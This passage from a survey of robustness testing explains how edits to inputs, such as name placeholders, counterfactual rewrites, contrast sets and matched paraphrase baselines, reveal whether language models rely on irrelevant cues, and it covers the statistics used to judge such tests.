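Testers can also edit questions for general-purpose language models. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) does this with CLadder, a set of yes/no questions about cause and effect that a program generates from a causal diagram and a list of probabilities. One question gives the probability that an alarm rings for people who drink coffee (66%) and for people who don't (42%), then asks whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. The answer follows from the numbers, so changing the names of the things involved shouldn't affect it.

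Yu and Zhou replaced those names with placeholders. "Smoking" became X1, "cancer" became X2, and the numbers and the rest of the wording stayed the same. A model that works from the numbers should give the same answer, but one that relies on having learned that smoking causes cancer might not.

They also edited two sets of multiple-choice questions. CRASS covers what would have happened if something had been different, and e-CARE covers everyday causes and effects. These questions have no list of variables, so a program replaced every noun. The table gives the change in accuracy on all three sets, as well as the accuracy on CLadder's questions about interventions, which are about what would happen if someone changed something.

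| Model | CLadder with names (%) | CLadder with placeholders (%) | Change on CLadder | Change on CRASS | Change on e-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 64.8 | 58.6 | −6.2 | −22.6 | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.8 | 52.0 | −9.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.4 | 51.2 | −7.2 | −34.0 | −11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8 | 53.6 | −6.2 | −30.7 | −10.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.0 | 55.4 | −8.6 | −20.9 | −13.8 |
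| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.6 | 60.8 | −9.8 | −22.3 | −19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68.2 | 63.0 | −5.2 | −33.6 | −19.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 63.8 | 57.0 | −6.8 | −27.0 | −12.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59.8 | 54.0 | −5.8 | −22.3 | −16.3 |
| Hermes 3 405B | 66.0 | 66.8 | +0.8 | −33.2 | −18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.0 | 54.8 | −10.2 | −32.1 | −16.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.6 | 51.2 | −8.4 | −35.8 | −20.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.6 | 50.8 | −9.8 | −37.6 | −20.5 |
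| Qwen3-Max | 63.8 | 58.8 | −5.0 | −22.8 | −18.4 |

Qwen2.5 7B's zeros are uninformative because it chose the same option for every question in CRASS and e-CARE.

The largest losses, on CRASS and e-CARE, are the least useful for testing whether a model depends on irrelevant words, because the nouns in those two sets are evidence words. Both sets test everyday knowledge, and without the nouns to show what the question is about, a person would often have to guess too.

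The CLadder edits are closer to a fair test, but some of them made the question ungrammatical or inconsistent. "Will drinking coffee increase the chance of ringing alarm?" became "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?". Yu and Zhou print three examples, chosen because Qwen2.5 14B's confidence fell the most on them. Two are ungrammatical, and the third uses X3 for freckles in the list of probabilities but asks about X2.

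Yu and Zhou acknowledge the bad grammar but argue that it can't be the main cause, because the five smallest models lost no accuracy on questions about which things tend to occur together. However, those models averaged only 50.8% even with the original names, so they were already near chance and their accuracy had little room to fall. The same problem affects a second check, in which the placeholders replaced made-up words and accuracy again hardly changed. Two of the five models gave the same answer to nearly all of those questions, and the other three scored near chance.

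The differences between topics are better evidence that familiar names matter. Accuracy fell by an average of 21.3 points on questions about vaccines and 12.1 on questions about smoking, but rose by 8.8 on questions about water. This is what one would expect if models were using what they had learned in training about vaccines and smoking, though the size of the drop varied a lot between models.

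Some models can also do better without names than their ordinary scores suggest. After Yu and Zhou put five solved questions in the prompt, Qwen2.5 14B answered 72.2% of the placeholder questions correctly, which was higher than its score on the original questions without examples. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer.

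*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that a newer model, GPT-5.5, needed familiar names. At medium reasoning, it scored 94.1% on CLadder's questions with nonsense words and 94.7% on a new set with ordinary words.

### Deleting one token at a time

Clarke and colleagues also looked for single words that could change a model's answer. They gave GPT-5.2 questions from CLadder about the overall probability of an outcome. They ran each question 100 times to measure the model's normal accuracy, then ran it another 100 times for each token, with only that token deleted.

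GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" lowered its accuracy to about 0%. The word was part of a variable's name and did not affect the calculation. On a nearly identical question with different names, GPT-5.2 was right 8% of the time, and deleting any one of several unimportant tokens raised its accuracy to almost 100%.

Clarke and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model uses superficial patterns. It shows that the answers depended on details that shouldn't matter, but not that GPT-5.2 had learned to associate "hard" with an answer. The deletion left the odd fragment "-working", which may have changed the answer. When many different deletions each reverse an answer, no single deleted word can explain the reversals.

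GPT-5.2 may also have been unable to do the calculation reliably in one step. It got 74.9% of these questions right without reasoning and 99.1% with it, so a single word may matter much less when the model reasons first.

Clarke and colleagues deleted much longer passages. Removing the background conditions, the description of the causal diagram, or both lowered five models' average accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

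One reason may be that CLadder's wording and numbers give away many of the answers. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on features such as the question's length, whether it contained certain phrases, and which of two probabilities was larger. It got 86.8% of the questions right. Because it combines many clues, deleting any one word might not change its answer, even though it does no causal reasoning.

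## Changing the evidence and checking that the answer changes

A classifier that always answers "positive" passes every test that uses meaning-preserving edits, but it fails a test that changes the evidence. Suppose a tester changes "excellent" to "dreadful" in 50 positive film reviews and makes the opposite change in 50 negative ones. Every answer should change, but none does. The classifier scores 50% on the 200 original and edited texts, and it never gets both versions of a review right.

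A classifier that uses only the director's name has the same fault, but it is harder to spot. Its answer stays the same when "excellent" becomes "superb", as it should, but also when "excellent" becomes "dreadful". Between September 2019 and May 2020, three groups of researchers published tests that can detect this fault.

### Reviews and sentence pairs rewritten by crowd workers

Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Two workers rewrote each of 2,500 reviews. The researchers rejected about 2% of the rewrites and kept one per review. They called the result *counterfactually augmented data*. Each rewrite took about five minutes and cost $0.65.

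The researchers then trained classifiers on the original reviews, the revised ones or both. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and of a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier that adds up word weights.

| Training reviews | SVM, original reviews | SVM, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
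| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

After training on original reviews, the SVM did no better on revised ones than a classifier that always answers "positive". Some of its mistakes probably came from irrelevant words such as "romantic", which had a large positive weight, and "horror", which had a large negative one. Workers left such words in place when they rewrote a review to reverse its sentiment, so the words no longer predicted the label in training data that combined original and revised reviews.

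Irrelevant words may not explain the whole drop, though. One worker changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", and another put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and added "who are they kidding?". A classifier that adds up word weights can't capture how either edit changes the meaning. The workers also seem to have had writing habits of their own, since BERT distinguished original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time.

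For natural language inference (NLI), workers rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels. BERT, trained on 500,000 original SNLI pairs, scored 90.4% on original pairs, 74.3% on pairs with a rewritten hypothesis and 54.3% on pairs with a rewritten premise.

The new premises are a particularly good test for a model that reads only the hypothesis. Such a model scored 69.0% on the original pairs and 15.4% on those with new premises, far below the 34.6% it would have got by always choosing the most common label. Changing the premise doesn't change this model's input, so it repeats its original answer. If that answer was right for the original pair, it is wrong for both new ones. If it was wrong, it is right for one of the two. The model was wrong on 31.0% of the original pairs, so its expected score on the new ones is half of that, or 15.5%.

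### Contrast sets written by experts

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that the people who build a dataset write the edits themselves, because they know best what it should test. The builders list the abilities that the dataset should test, take examples from its test set, and make small changes that usually change the correct answer. They don't look at a model's answers while writing the edits, so the edits don't target one model's weaknesses. The edited versions of an example form its *contrast set*.

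The main score is *consistency*, the share of contrast sets for which a model gets the original and every edited version right. A model that always answers "positive" has a consistency of zero on sentiment pairs with opposite labels. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and most edits took one to three minutes. The table shows five of the datasets.

| Task | Score on originals | Score on edited versions | Consistency |
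|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Whether a sentence is true of two photos | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Which word a phrase attaches to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The consistency scores aren't comparable between rows, because larger sets are harder to get entirely right. The yes/no questions had about five edited versions per set, while each film review had one.

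In nearly all of the 22% of film-review pairs that BERT failed, it gave both versions the same answer when the answer should have changed. Adding its accuracies on the two versions and subtracting the consistency gives about 100%, so BERT got at least one version of nearly every review right. If it got one version right and the other wrong, it must have given both the same answer.

The edited reviews were not noticeably harder for people. Researchers who hadn't written the edits scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. On a reading task about who or what a passage refers to, their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so added difficulty may explain part of the model's 15-point drop on that task.

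The last row of the table is the clearest case of a model failing to respond to changed evidence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The model usually attached the phrase to the same word whatever came after "with". Gardner and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the words "demanded talks with" and hardly uses the words that follow.

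### CheckList's matching edits

In CheckList, which the first section introduced, Ribeiro and colleagues give testers a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation or names, and whose columns are types of test. Besides invariance and directional tests, the grid includes *minimum functionality tests*, which are simple examples with known answers. Many come from templates, such as one that produces "I didn't love the food". Google's sentiment service misclassified 76.4% of the examples from that template.

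One pair of tests uses the same edit to check for both faults. The task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. Replacing a person's name in both questions shouldn't change the answer, but replacing it in only one should make the questions different. BERT failed 11.8% of the tests that replaced the name in both questions and 35.1% of those that replaced it in one. For RoBERTa, the figures were 9.4% and 30.1%. Both models therefore missed the relevant change about three times as often as they reacted to the irrelevant one.

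Edits to smaller words caused more failures. BERT failed 98.0% of tests with pairs such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?", although it was 91.1% accurate on the ordinary test data. RoBERTa failed 34.4% of these tests.

The grid also helps people think of tests. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test BERT on the Quora task. Those given the list of abilities and the templates found an average of 6.2 bugs they considered worth investigating, compared with 2.2 for those given neither.

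### Programs that write the edits

Writing edits by hand is slow, so Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, trained a language model to write them. MiCE works in two stages:

1. The program hides the words that most affect the classifier's output, according to its gradients. It trains an editing model to fill in the gaps, given the rest of the text and its label.
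2. To edit a new text, the program hides some of its words and gives the editing model a different label. The editing model suggests 15 ways to fill the gaps, and the classifier scores them. The program tries hiding different shares of the text, up to 55%, and keeps the three most promising versions for the next round. It stops when the classifier gives the new label, or after three rounds.

On IMDB reviews, MiCE flipped RoBERTa's answer every time and changed an average of 17.3% of the words. On multiple-choice reading questions, it succeeded 91.5% of the time and changed an average of 33.1% of the words.

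However, MiCE keeps only edits that change the classifier's answer, whether or not they change the correct one, so it can't find cases where the classifier ignores changed evidence. A person also has to determine the correct answer after each edit.

MiCE is better suited to finding out what a classifier relies on. In one very favourable review, changing the rating from 7/10 to 4/10 was enough to make RoBERTa answer "negative". Ross and colleagues examined 902 reviews for which MiCE had flipped the classifier's answer with very small edits, and found that these edits changed ratings unusually often. They call this reliance on ratings a dataset artifact, but a rating is good evidence of what the reviewer thought, and Kaushik and colleagues' workers changed ratings too. The problem is that RoBERTa gives the rating more weight than everything else in the review.

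Ross and colleagues describe Polyjuice, another program from 2021, as a general-purpose generator that doesn't aim for a particular target. Its edits could include ones that a classifier wrongly ignores, but people would still have to label them.

### Why training on revised examples helped less than hoped

Kaushik and colleagues hoped their revised examples would also be useful for training, and they were for sentiment classification. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews after training on a mixture of original and revised film reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on the same total number of film reviews, all original.

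The results for NLI were worse. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding revised pairs helped models on new kinds of text, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs. Training on the revised pairs could also make models less robust on deliberately difficult examples.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) offers the explanation that the edits change only some of the evidence words, and a model can learn to ignore the rest. The worker who wrote "is supposed to be fantastic" left "fantastic" in a review that was now negative. The word then appears once with each label, just as "romantic" would. A simple classifier trained on many such pairs would learn that neither word matters, although "fantastic" is usually good evidence of a positive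 opinion.

Kaushik and colleagues' data suggests that a single rewrite leaves out a lot of the evidence in a review. When two workers rewrote the same review, the positions that both changed made up 25.5% of the positions that either changed. For the longest reviews, the overlap was 16.2%. Editing many different sets of words could therefore change the answer, and the training data included only one set per review.

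More varied edits may help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model make larger edits while keeping each text similar to the original. In some settings, training on these texts worked better than training on texts edited by people.

The problem matters less when the revised examples are used only for testing. If "fantastic" stays in a review that is now clearly negative, the review is still a fair test. But the tester can't conclude that a model handles kinds of evidence that nobody edited.

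### Swapping one word in a programming problem

The same kind of test works on models that write code. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited 50 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and gave them to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one experiment, they deleted more of the description at each of ten steps. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 replaced one more word at each step, up to ten in total, to change the task, for example by turning "max" into "min".

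They ran each program on the tests for the original problem. A program that passed had solved the original problem, so they counted a failure as a sign that the model had adapted to the new one.

| Edit | Passed the original tests, function name shown | Passed the original tests, function name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 85% | 65% |
| Replacing words to change the task | 46% | 34% |

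Ismailov and Asanova conclude that models ignore missing words and often ignore changed ones too. Only 54% of programs adapted to the replacements. This figure covers three of the six models, because the other three, which are reasoning models, received only the problems with hidden function names.

The 54% could be too high or too low. About 8% to 15% of programs failed even when the problem was unchanged, so a program that fails the old tests may simply be wrong. Some replacements may also not have changed the correct output on those tests, so a program that passed could be right for the new task too. Writing new tests for each edited problem would show whether each program solves the new task, the old one or neither.

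The models may also have memorised the problems. LeetCode's problems are public, and a model that solves one with most of the description removed must be getting the missing details from somewhere else. It could recognise the problem from the function name or the few remaining words. If it then reproduces a memorised solution, it may ignore a changed word that it would use in an unfamiliar problem. Fifty problems are also a small sample, even with 11,853 programs generated from them, because versions of the same problem are likely to succeed or fail together.

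Deletion is not clearly harmless either. Ismailov and Asanova describe it as mostly noise that a model should ignore or ask about, but they also criticise the models for passing when so much is missing. A person would probably ask for the missing details, but the instructions required the models to answer with code. The amount deleted is also unclear, because the paper refers to losing 90% of the description but describes each step as deleting 10% of the remaining words, which would leave about 35% after ten steps.

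Ismailov and Asanova replaced the function name with the neutral word "solved" to see how much the models relied on it. More programs then failed the original tests in both experiments, so the models were clearly using the name. That isn't always a mistake, because the name is useful evidence of the task when most of the description is missing. But if one word of the description has changed, the old name may contradict the new instructions. For example, if a function is still called "findMax" but the text asks for a minimum, a programmer might reasonably wonder which is wrong.

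### Which changes hurt which tasks

In both of these experiments, the correct answer after an edit was uncertain. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *FLUKE* by having people check the edited texts. GPT-4o made 17 kinds of small change, from misspellings to a rewrite in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. For four classification tasks, up to four people judged whether each change followed the instructions and read naturally. Other people then labelled the edited text without seeing the original label, and the researchers dropped texts with no clear answer. For the other two tasks, the researchers checked the edited texts themselves.

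They tested eight models, ranging from BERT to GPT-5, on about 100 texts for each kind of change in each task. Their score is

U = (100/N) Σ |m − o|,

where N is the number of texts, o is 1 if the model is right on the original and 0 if it is wrong, and m is the same for the edited version. If an edit changes the correct label, a model has to change its answer to stay right. For example, adding or removing negation changed the correct label in 53% of the sentiment examples. A classifier that always answers "positive" would therefore score 53 on negation, and close to zero on edits that leave the label alone.

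The table shows average scores for six kinds of change. In *coreference*, the model decides who a pronoun refers to. In *name recognition*, it finds the names of people, places and other things. The maths problems come from GSM8K.

| Change | Sentiment | Coreference | Contradictions in dialogue | Name recognition | Maths | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 2.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
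| Capital letters | 2.5 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Active to passive | 6.8 | 26.2 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Unfamiliar names and cultural terms | 6.0 | 8.2 | 12.4 | 25.8 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Negation | 19.1 | 24.4 | 30.0 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| Singlish | 6.5 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 12.8 |

Negation had the largest effect on four of the six tasks and little effect on name recognition, where it rarely matters. Passive sentences mainly hurt coreference, probably because they change the order in which people are mentioned. Capital letters mattered most for name recognition, where they are a useful clue.

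In one maths problem, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys in a class are on a sports team, and the question is how many students are not. The edit inserted "not", so the fractions described the students who were not on the team. GPT-5 scored 7 on the negated maths problems and DeepSeek R1 scored 9, while the three models without built-in reasoning scored 15 to 18. Using a larger model didn't fix the failures. Llama 3.1 scored 22 with 8 billion parameters, 17 with 70 billion and 18 with 405 billion. Otmakhova and colleagues attribute failures on problems like this to memorisation.

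The scores count failures to respond, but they also rise when a model goes from wrong to right. This explains much of the 25.8 for unfamiliar names, because most models found the new names easier to recognise. If a model gets both versions wrong, that adds nothing to the score, even if the model ignored the change. The highest average, 30.0 for negation in dialogue, depends on labels that people often disagreed about (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39).

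Some of the changes in correctness may not have been caused by the edits. Otmakhova and colleagues ran GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 with a setting that adds randomness to their answers, so either model could have answered differently on a second try even if the text had not changed.

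## Comparing flips with those caused by harmless edits

If a model's answer flips when a tester changes a patient's gender, the model may be relying on gender, or its answers may flip after almost any edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They picked 919 questions about diagnosis in which the patient's gender should make no difference, and swapped all the gendered words, such as "he" for "she". An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. They also had GPT-5.2 reword one sentence in each original question, changing about as many tokens as the gender swap had. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.1% of its answers after this rewording.

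A gap of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance. Its *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least this large if both edits had the same effect, was 0.27. Without the paraphrases, a tester might have concluded that gender decides about one diagnosis in seven. A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording (p = 0.04). This is some evidence that the larger model reacts to gender in particular, but rewording alone could account for most of its flips.

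### Why every edit is also a change of wording

Changing a patient's gender in a prompt also changes the wording, and the model may react to the wording rather than the gender. For example, a tester could change "a 52-year-old man" to "a 52-year-old woman" or "a 52-year-old female patient". Both edits change the gender, but a model may answer differently after each because the words differ.

Researchers who study cause and effect call such an edit a *compound treatment*, because the change they want always comes with other changes. They can ignore the other changes if every way of making the intended change has the same effect, an assumption called *treatment variation irrelevance*. Yang and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for language models, so "the effect of gender on the answer" has no single value.

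One way to deal with this is to make the edit narrower. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency-room triage, swapped both the patient's gender and first name in its main test. It also included a version that changed only the gender, turning "Keisha, 59-year-old female" into "Keisha, 59-year-old male". This separates the effect of gender from that of the name, though Keisha is an unusual name for a man and the model might react to that. Another way is to make the same change in many different wordings of the input and see whether the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues instead measured how much rewording alone changes the answers and used that as the baseline.

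### Building a matched baseline edit

Their procedure works like this:

1. Count the tokens that the target edit inserts, deletes or replaces, and divide by the number of tokens in the original.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original, keeping its meaning and changing the same share of tokens.
3. Measure the result and ask for another attempt until the share is within half a percentage point of the target. If 50 attempts fail, keep the closest one that doesn't change too much.
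4. Run the model under test on the original, the target edit and the paraphrase.
5. For each input, compare the change caused by the target edit with the change caused by the paraphrase.

One input was a 58-token post from a woman whose arms hurt when she sneezed. The gender swap changed one token, so the paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

The harmless edits should be the same size as the edits being tested, because larger paraphrases cause more flips. Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could look after themselves at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of its answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%. Harmless edits that are too large could therefore hide a real effect, while ones that are too small could make an ordinary reaction to rewording look like a special sensitivity to the words being tested.

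Matching works well for small edits. Of the 200 paraphrases made to match gender edits, 98% were within the tolerance. But when the target edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases were within the tolerance, and all the others changed too little.

A baseline edit should match the tested edit in kind as well as size. Swapping "film" for "movie" is a reasonable baseline for replacing "Spielberg", but it changes an ordinary word rather than a name. If the model reacts to any change of name, that baseline will make the model seem to depend on "Spielberg" in particular. Swapping one unknown director for another would be a closer comparison, like the random names that Eshuijs and colleagues used with their planted actors. Misspellings need their own controls, as described earlier.

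### Running the same input more than once

Some flips happen without any edit. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A number called the *temperature* sets how random the choice is. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured such flips with a medical *agent*, a program in which a language model makes a series of decisions. They ran it ten times on each of 16 invented cases, changing nothing between runs, and recorded six yes/no decisions.

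Two runs on the same case led to different decisions 8.7% of the time on average. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the temperature to 0 should remove the randomness, and it did for three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own machines, but runs of a model hosted by an outside company still differed.

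Researchers should measure sampling noise on the same system they use for the main test. *EQUITRIAGE* measured it for Gemini 3 Flash through one online service but ran the main test through another, and warns that the noise may differ between the two.

Subtracting the noise from the flip rate isn't enough, as Bellibatlu and colleagues show with a short calculation. Let p be the probability that the model answers "yes" to the original, and q the probability that it answers "yes" to the edited version. Two runs on the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). One run on each version disagrees with probability

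p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)².

The first part is the average noise of the two versions. The edit adds only the square of its effect on the probability of "yes", so an edit that raises that probability by 10 percentage points adds 1 percentage point to the expected flip rate.

In an extreme case, the flip rate can equal the noise even though the edit completely determines the model's answer. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time on the original and every time on the edited version. One run on each will disagree half the time, but so will two runs on the original. The direction of the flips would reveal the edit's effect, since every flip goes from "no" to "yes".

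Repeated runs also help because they let the tester estimate p and q directly. For the main model, taking the majority answer of five runs removed 39% of the noise. With only 16 cases, though, the true figure could be from 18% to 64%.

### Three ways to measure a change

The *flip rate* needs only the model's answers, but it misses smaller changes in probability and ignores direction.

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD), which Tao and colleagues used to compare kinds of noise, takes in all the probabilities. Write P and Q for the sets of probabilities before and after an edit, and M for their average. Then

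JSD = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)],

where each sum runs over the possible answers k. The highest possible value is 1, when the two sets have no answer in common. Yang and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is the kind of sum that appears twice in this formula, but compares P with Q directly. Both measures pick up changes that the flip rate misses, but neither shows direction. They also need the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

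The *signed regression coefficient* measures direction. Code each edit as d = +1 or −1, for example +1 for changing a man to a woman and −1 for the reverse. Let Δ be the log-odds after the target edit minus the log-odds after the baseline edit. With this coding, the coefficient in Yang and colleagues' simplest model is just an average over the N inputs:

β = (1/N) Σ dΔ.

If β is negative, changing a man to a woman lowers the log-odds. This measure misses effects that go in opposite directions on different inputs, because they cancel out. It also requires an edit with two natural directions.

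The table uses invented probabilities to show how the three can disagree.

| Probability of "yes", before and after | Flip? | JSD | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.45 | Yes | 0.007 | −0.40 |
| 0.95 to 0.85 | No | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | No | 0.021 | +1.21 |

Of the three changes, the only flip has the smallest Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). The other two have the same JSD but go in opposite directions, so they average to zero if the tester keeps track of direction.

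In simulations where the true effect was known, Yang and colleagues found that JSD and KL detected moderate effects far more often than the flip rate did. The difference was largest when the model gave nearly every input the same answer, since few answers were close to flipping.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a tester has 500 inputs. The target edit flips 60 answers (12%) and the matched baseline edit flips 45 (9%). Both edits flip the answer for 25 of the inputs.

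| | Baseline edit flips the answer | Baseline edit doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target edit flips the answer | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Target edit doesn't | 20 | 420 | 440 |
| Total | 45 | 455 | 500 |

The target edit's flip rate is 3 percentage points higher than the baseline's. If the two edits flipped answers independently, only about five inputs would flip under both, but 25 did. This suggests that some inputs flip after many kinds of edit, which is a good reason to compare the edits on the same inputs.

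*McNemar's test* does this by using only the inputs on which the two edits had different results. Here the target edit alone flipped 35 and the baseline edit alone flipped 20. If the edits were equally disruptive, each of these 55 inputs would be equally likely to fall in either group. The test statistic is

(35 − 20)² / (35 + 20) = 225/55 = 4.09.

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so this one is barely significant. But the formula treats whole-number counts as if they could take any value, and many testers correct for that by subtracting 1 from the difference before squaring it. The statistic is then 14²/55 = 3.56, which is not significant. The tester should choose the version before seeing the data, and shouldn't make much of a result that depends on the choice. A 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from about 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points, so the data are consistent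 with anything from almost no effect to a flip rate well above the baseline.

If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the two edits as separate groups of 500 inputs, the p-value would rise from 0.04 to 0.12. Pairing has the same advantage in UNMASK, where Ravuru and Srivastava use a paired t-test on changes in probability.

If we test 12 edits that have no special effect, there is a good chance that at least one will pass at the 5% level. To account for this, the *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 12 needs a p-value below about 0.4%. The invented result would fail by a wide margin and would need about 1,000 inputs with the same proportions to pass.

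McNemar's test can also check whether answers flip more often in one direction. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend comparing the number of answers that change from "yes" to "no" with the number that change from "no" to "yes". The comparison needs only one run of each version if there are enough independent inputs, because random flips should go both ways equally often.

### MedPerturb's original claim

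Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) reported in *The MedPerturb Dataset* that language models react more than people to changes in a patient's gender and style of writing. They took 100 cases from cancer patients' questions and medical posts on Reddit, and made four edited versions of each. Two swapped or removed the patient's gender, one made the patient sound unsure, and one added "colorful" language such as "wow" and "really". Four models and a group of 36 medical students decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed tests or a referral.

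The researchers measured stability with *mutual information*, which is high when knowing the answer to one version helps predict the answer to the other:

MI = Σ P(a, b) log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

Here a is the answer to the original, b is the answer to the edited version, and the sum covers all four combinations of "yes" and "no". The students scored higher than the models for nearly every question and edit.

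No student saw two versions of the same case, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. Students often disagreed about the same case, which should have made the human answers look less stable.

A model that nearly always gives the same answer can't have high mutual information, though, even if its answers never change. In an invented example, a model that answers "yes" to 99 of 100 cases and never changes an answer scores only 0.06, while people who are split evenly between "yes" and "no" and change one answer in ten score 0.37. The models in MedPerturb almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or referrals, so some of their low scores may have come from one-sided answers rather than unstable ones.

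### The reanalysis with a baseline

Yang and colleagues repeated the gender and style tests on two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On each model, they tested four kinds of edit on three questions using five measures, for 120 tests in total. When they compared the edits with matched paraphrases, only 5 tests were significant, all for colorful language on the smaller model. Those five came from two of the questions, measured in different ways, so they amount to two findings. None of the gender tests was significant.

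The colorful result may be too large, because many of the paraphrases for that edit changed fewer tokens than the edit did. The edit was also far from minimal, with 222 token changes to the 58-token post about sneezing.

Yang and colleagues also compared each edit with sampling noise alone, running each version ten times. The effect was larger than the noise in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those 14 were no longer significant when compared with paraphrases. Repeated runs can show whether an edit had an effect, but not whether a harmless edit would have had as large an effect. The two tests also used different statistics, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference in results.

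The reanalysis undermines the explanation that models react to gender cues, at least for these two models. It doesn't test the claim that models are less stable than people, since it included no human answers. That claim could be true even if the models were reacting only to the rewording.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used practising doctors instead of students in a larger follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity*. To exclude edits that changed the right answer, they kept only cases in which most doctors gave the same recommendation before and after the edit. On those cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points, Qwen2.5 32B's by 13.0 and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model's by 14.2. The doctors' own accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but it could hardly have fallen much, because their majority recommendation stayed the same in every case kept.

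Falls of 13 or 14 points are too large to dismiss as sampling noise, which affects the original and edited versions alike. But the edited versions included no plain paraphrase, so rewording alone could still have caused the falls. Some of the rewording was also awkward. The model that wrote the colorful versions was given the example "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze?".

### Whether the method can find a real effect

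A test that rarely gives a positive result could be too strict. Yang and colleagues checked for this by swapping the patient's gender and then asking, "Is this patient male?" The swap flipped 87% of the smaller Llama model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, while paraphrases flipped about 3% and none, respectively. When they made the patient one year older, which shouldn't affect the answer, only one of the five measures was significant for the smaller model, and barely so (p = 0.046).

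They also found a much subtler effect in real biographies of professors and nurses. They asked Qwen3 32B for each person's profession, then repeated the test with the gendered words swapped. Changing the words from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 compared with a paraphrase. Yet across 4,472 biographies, the gender swap flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

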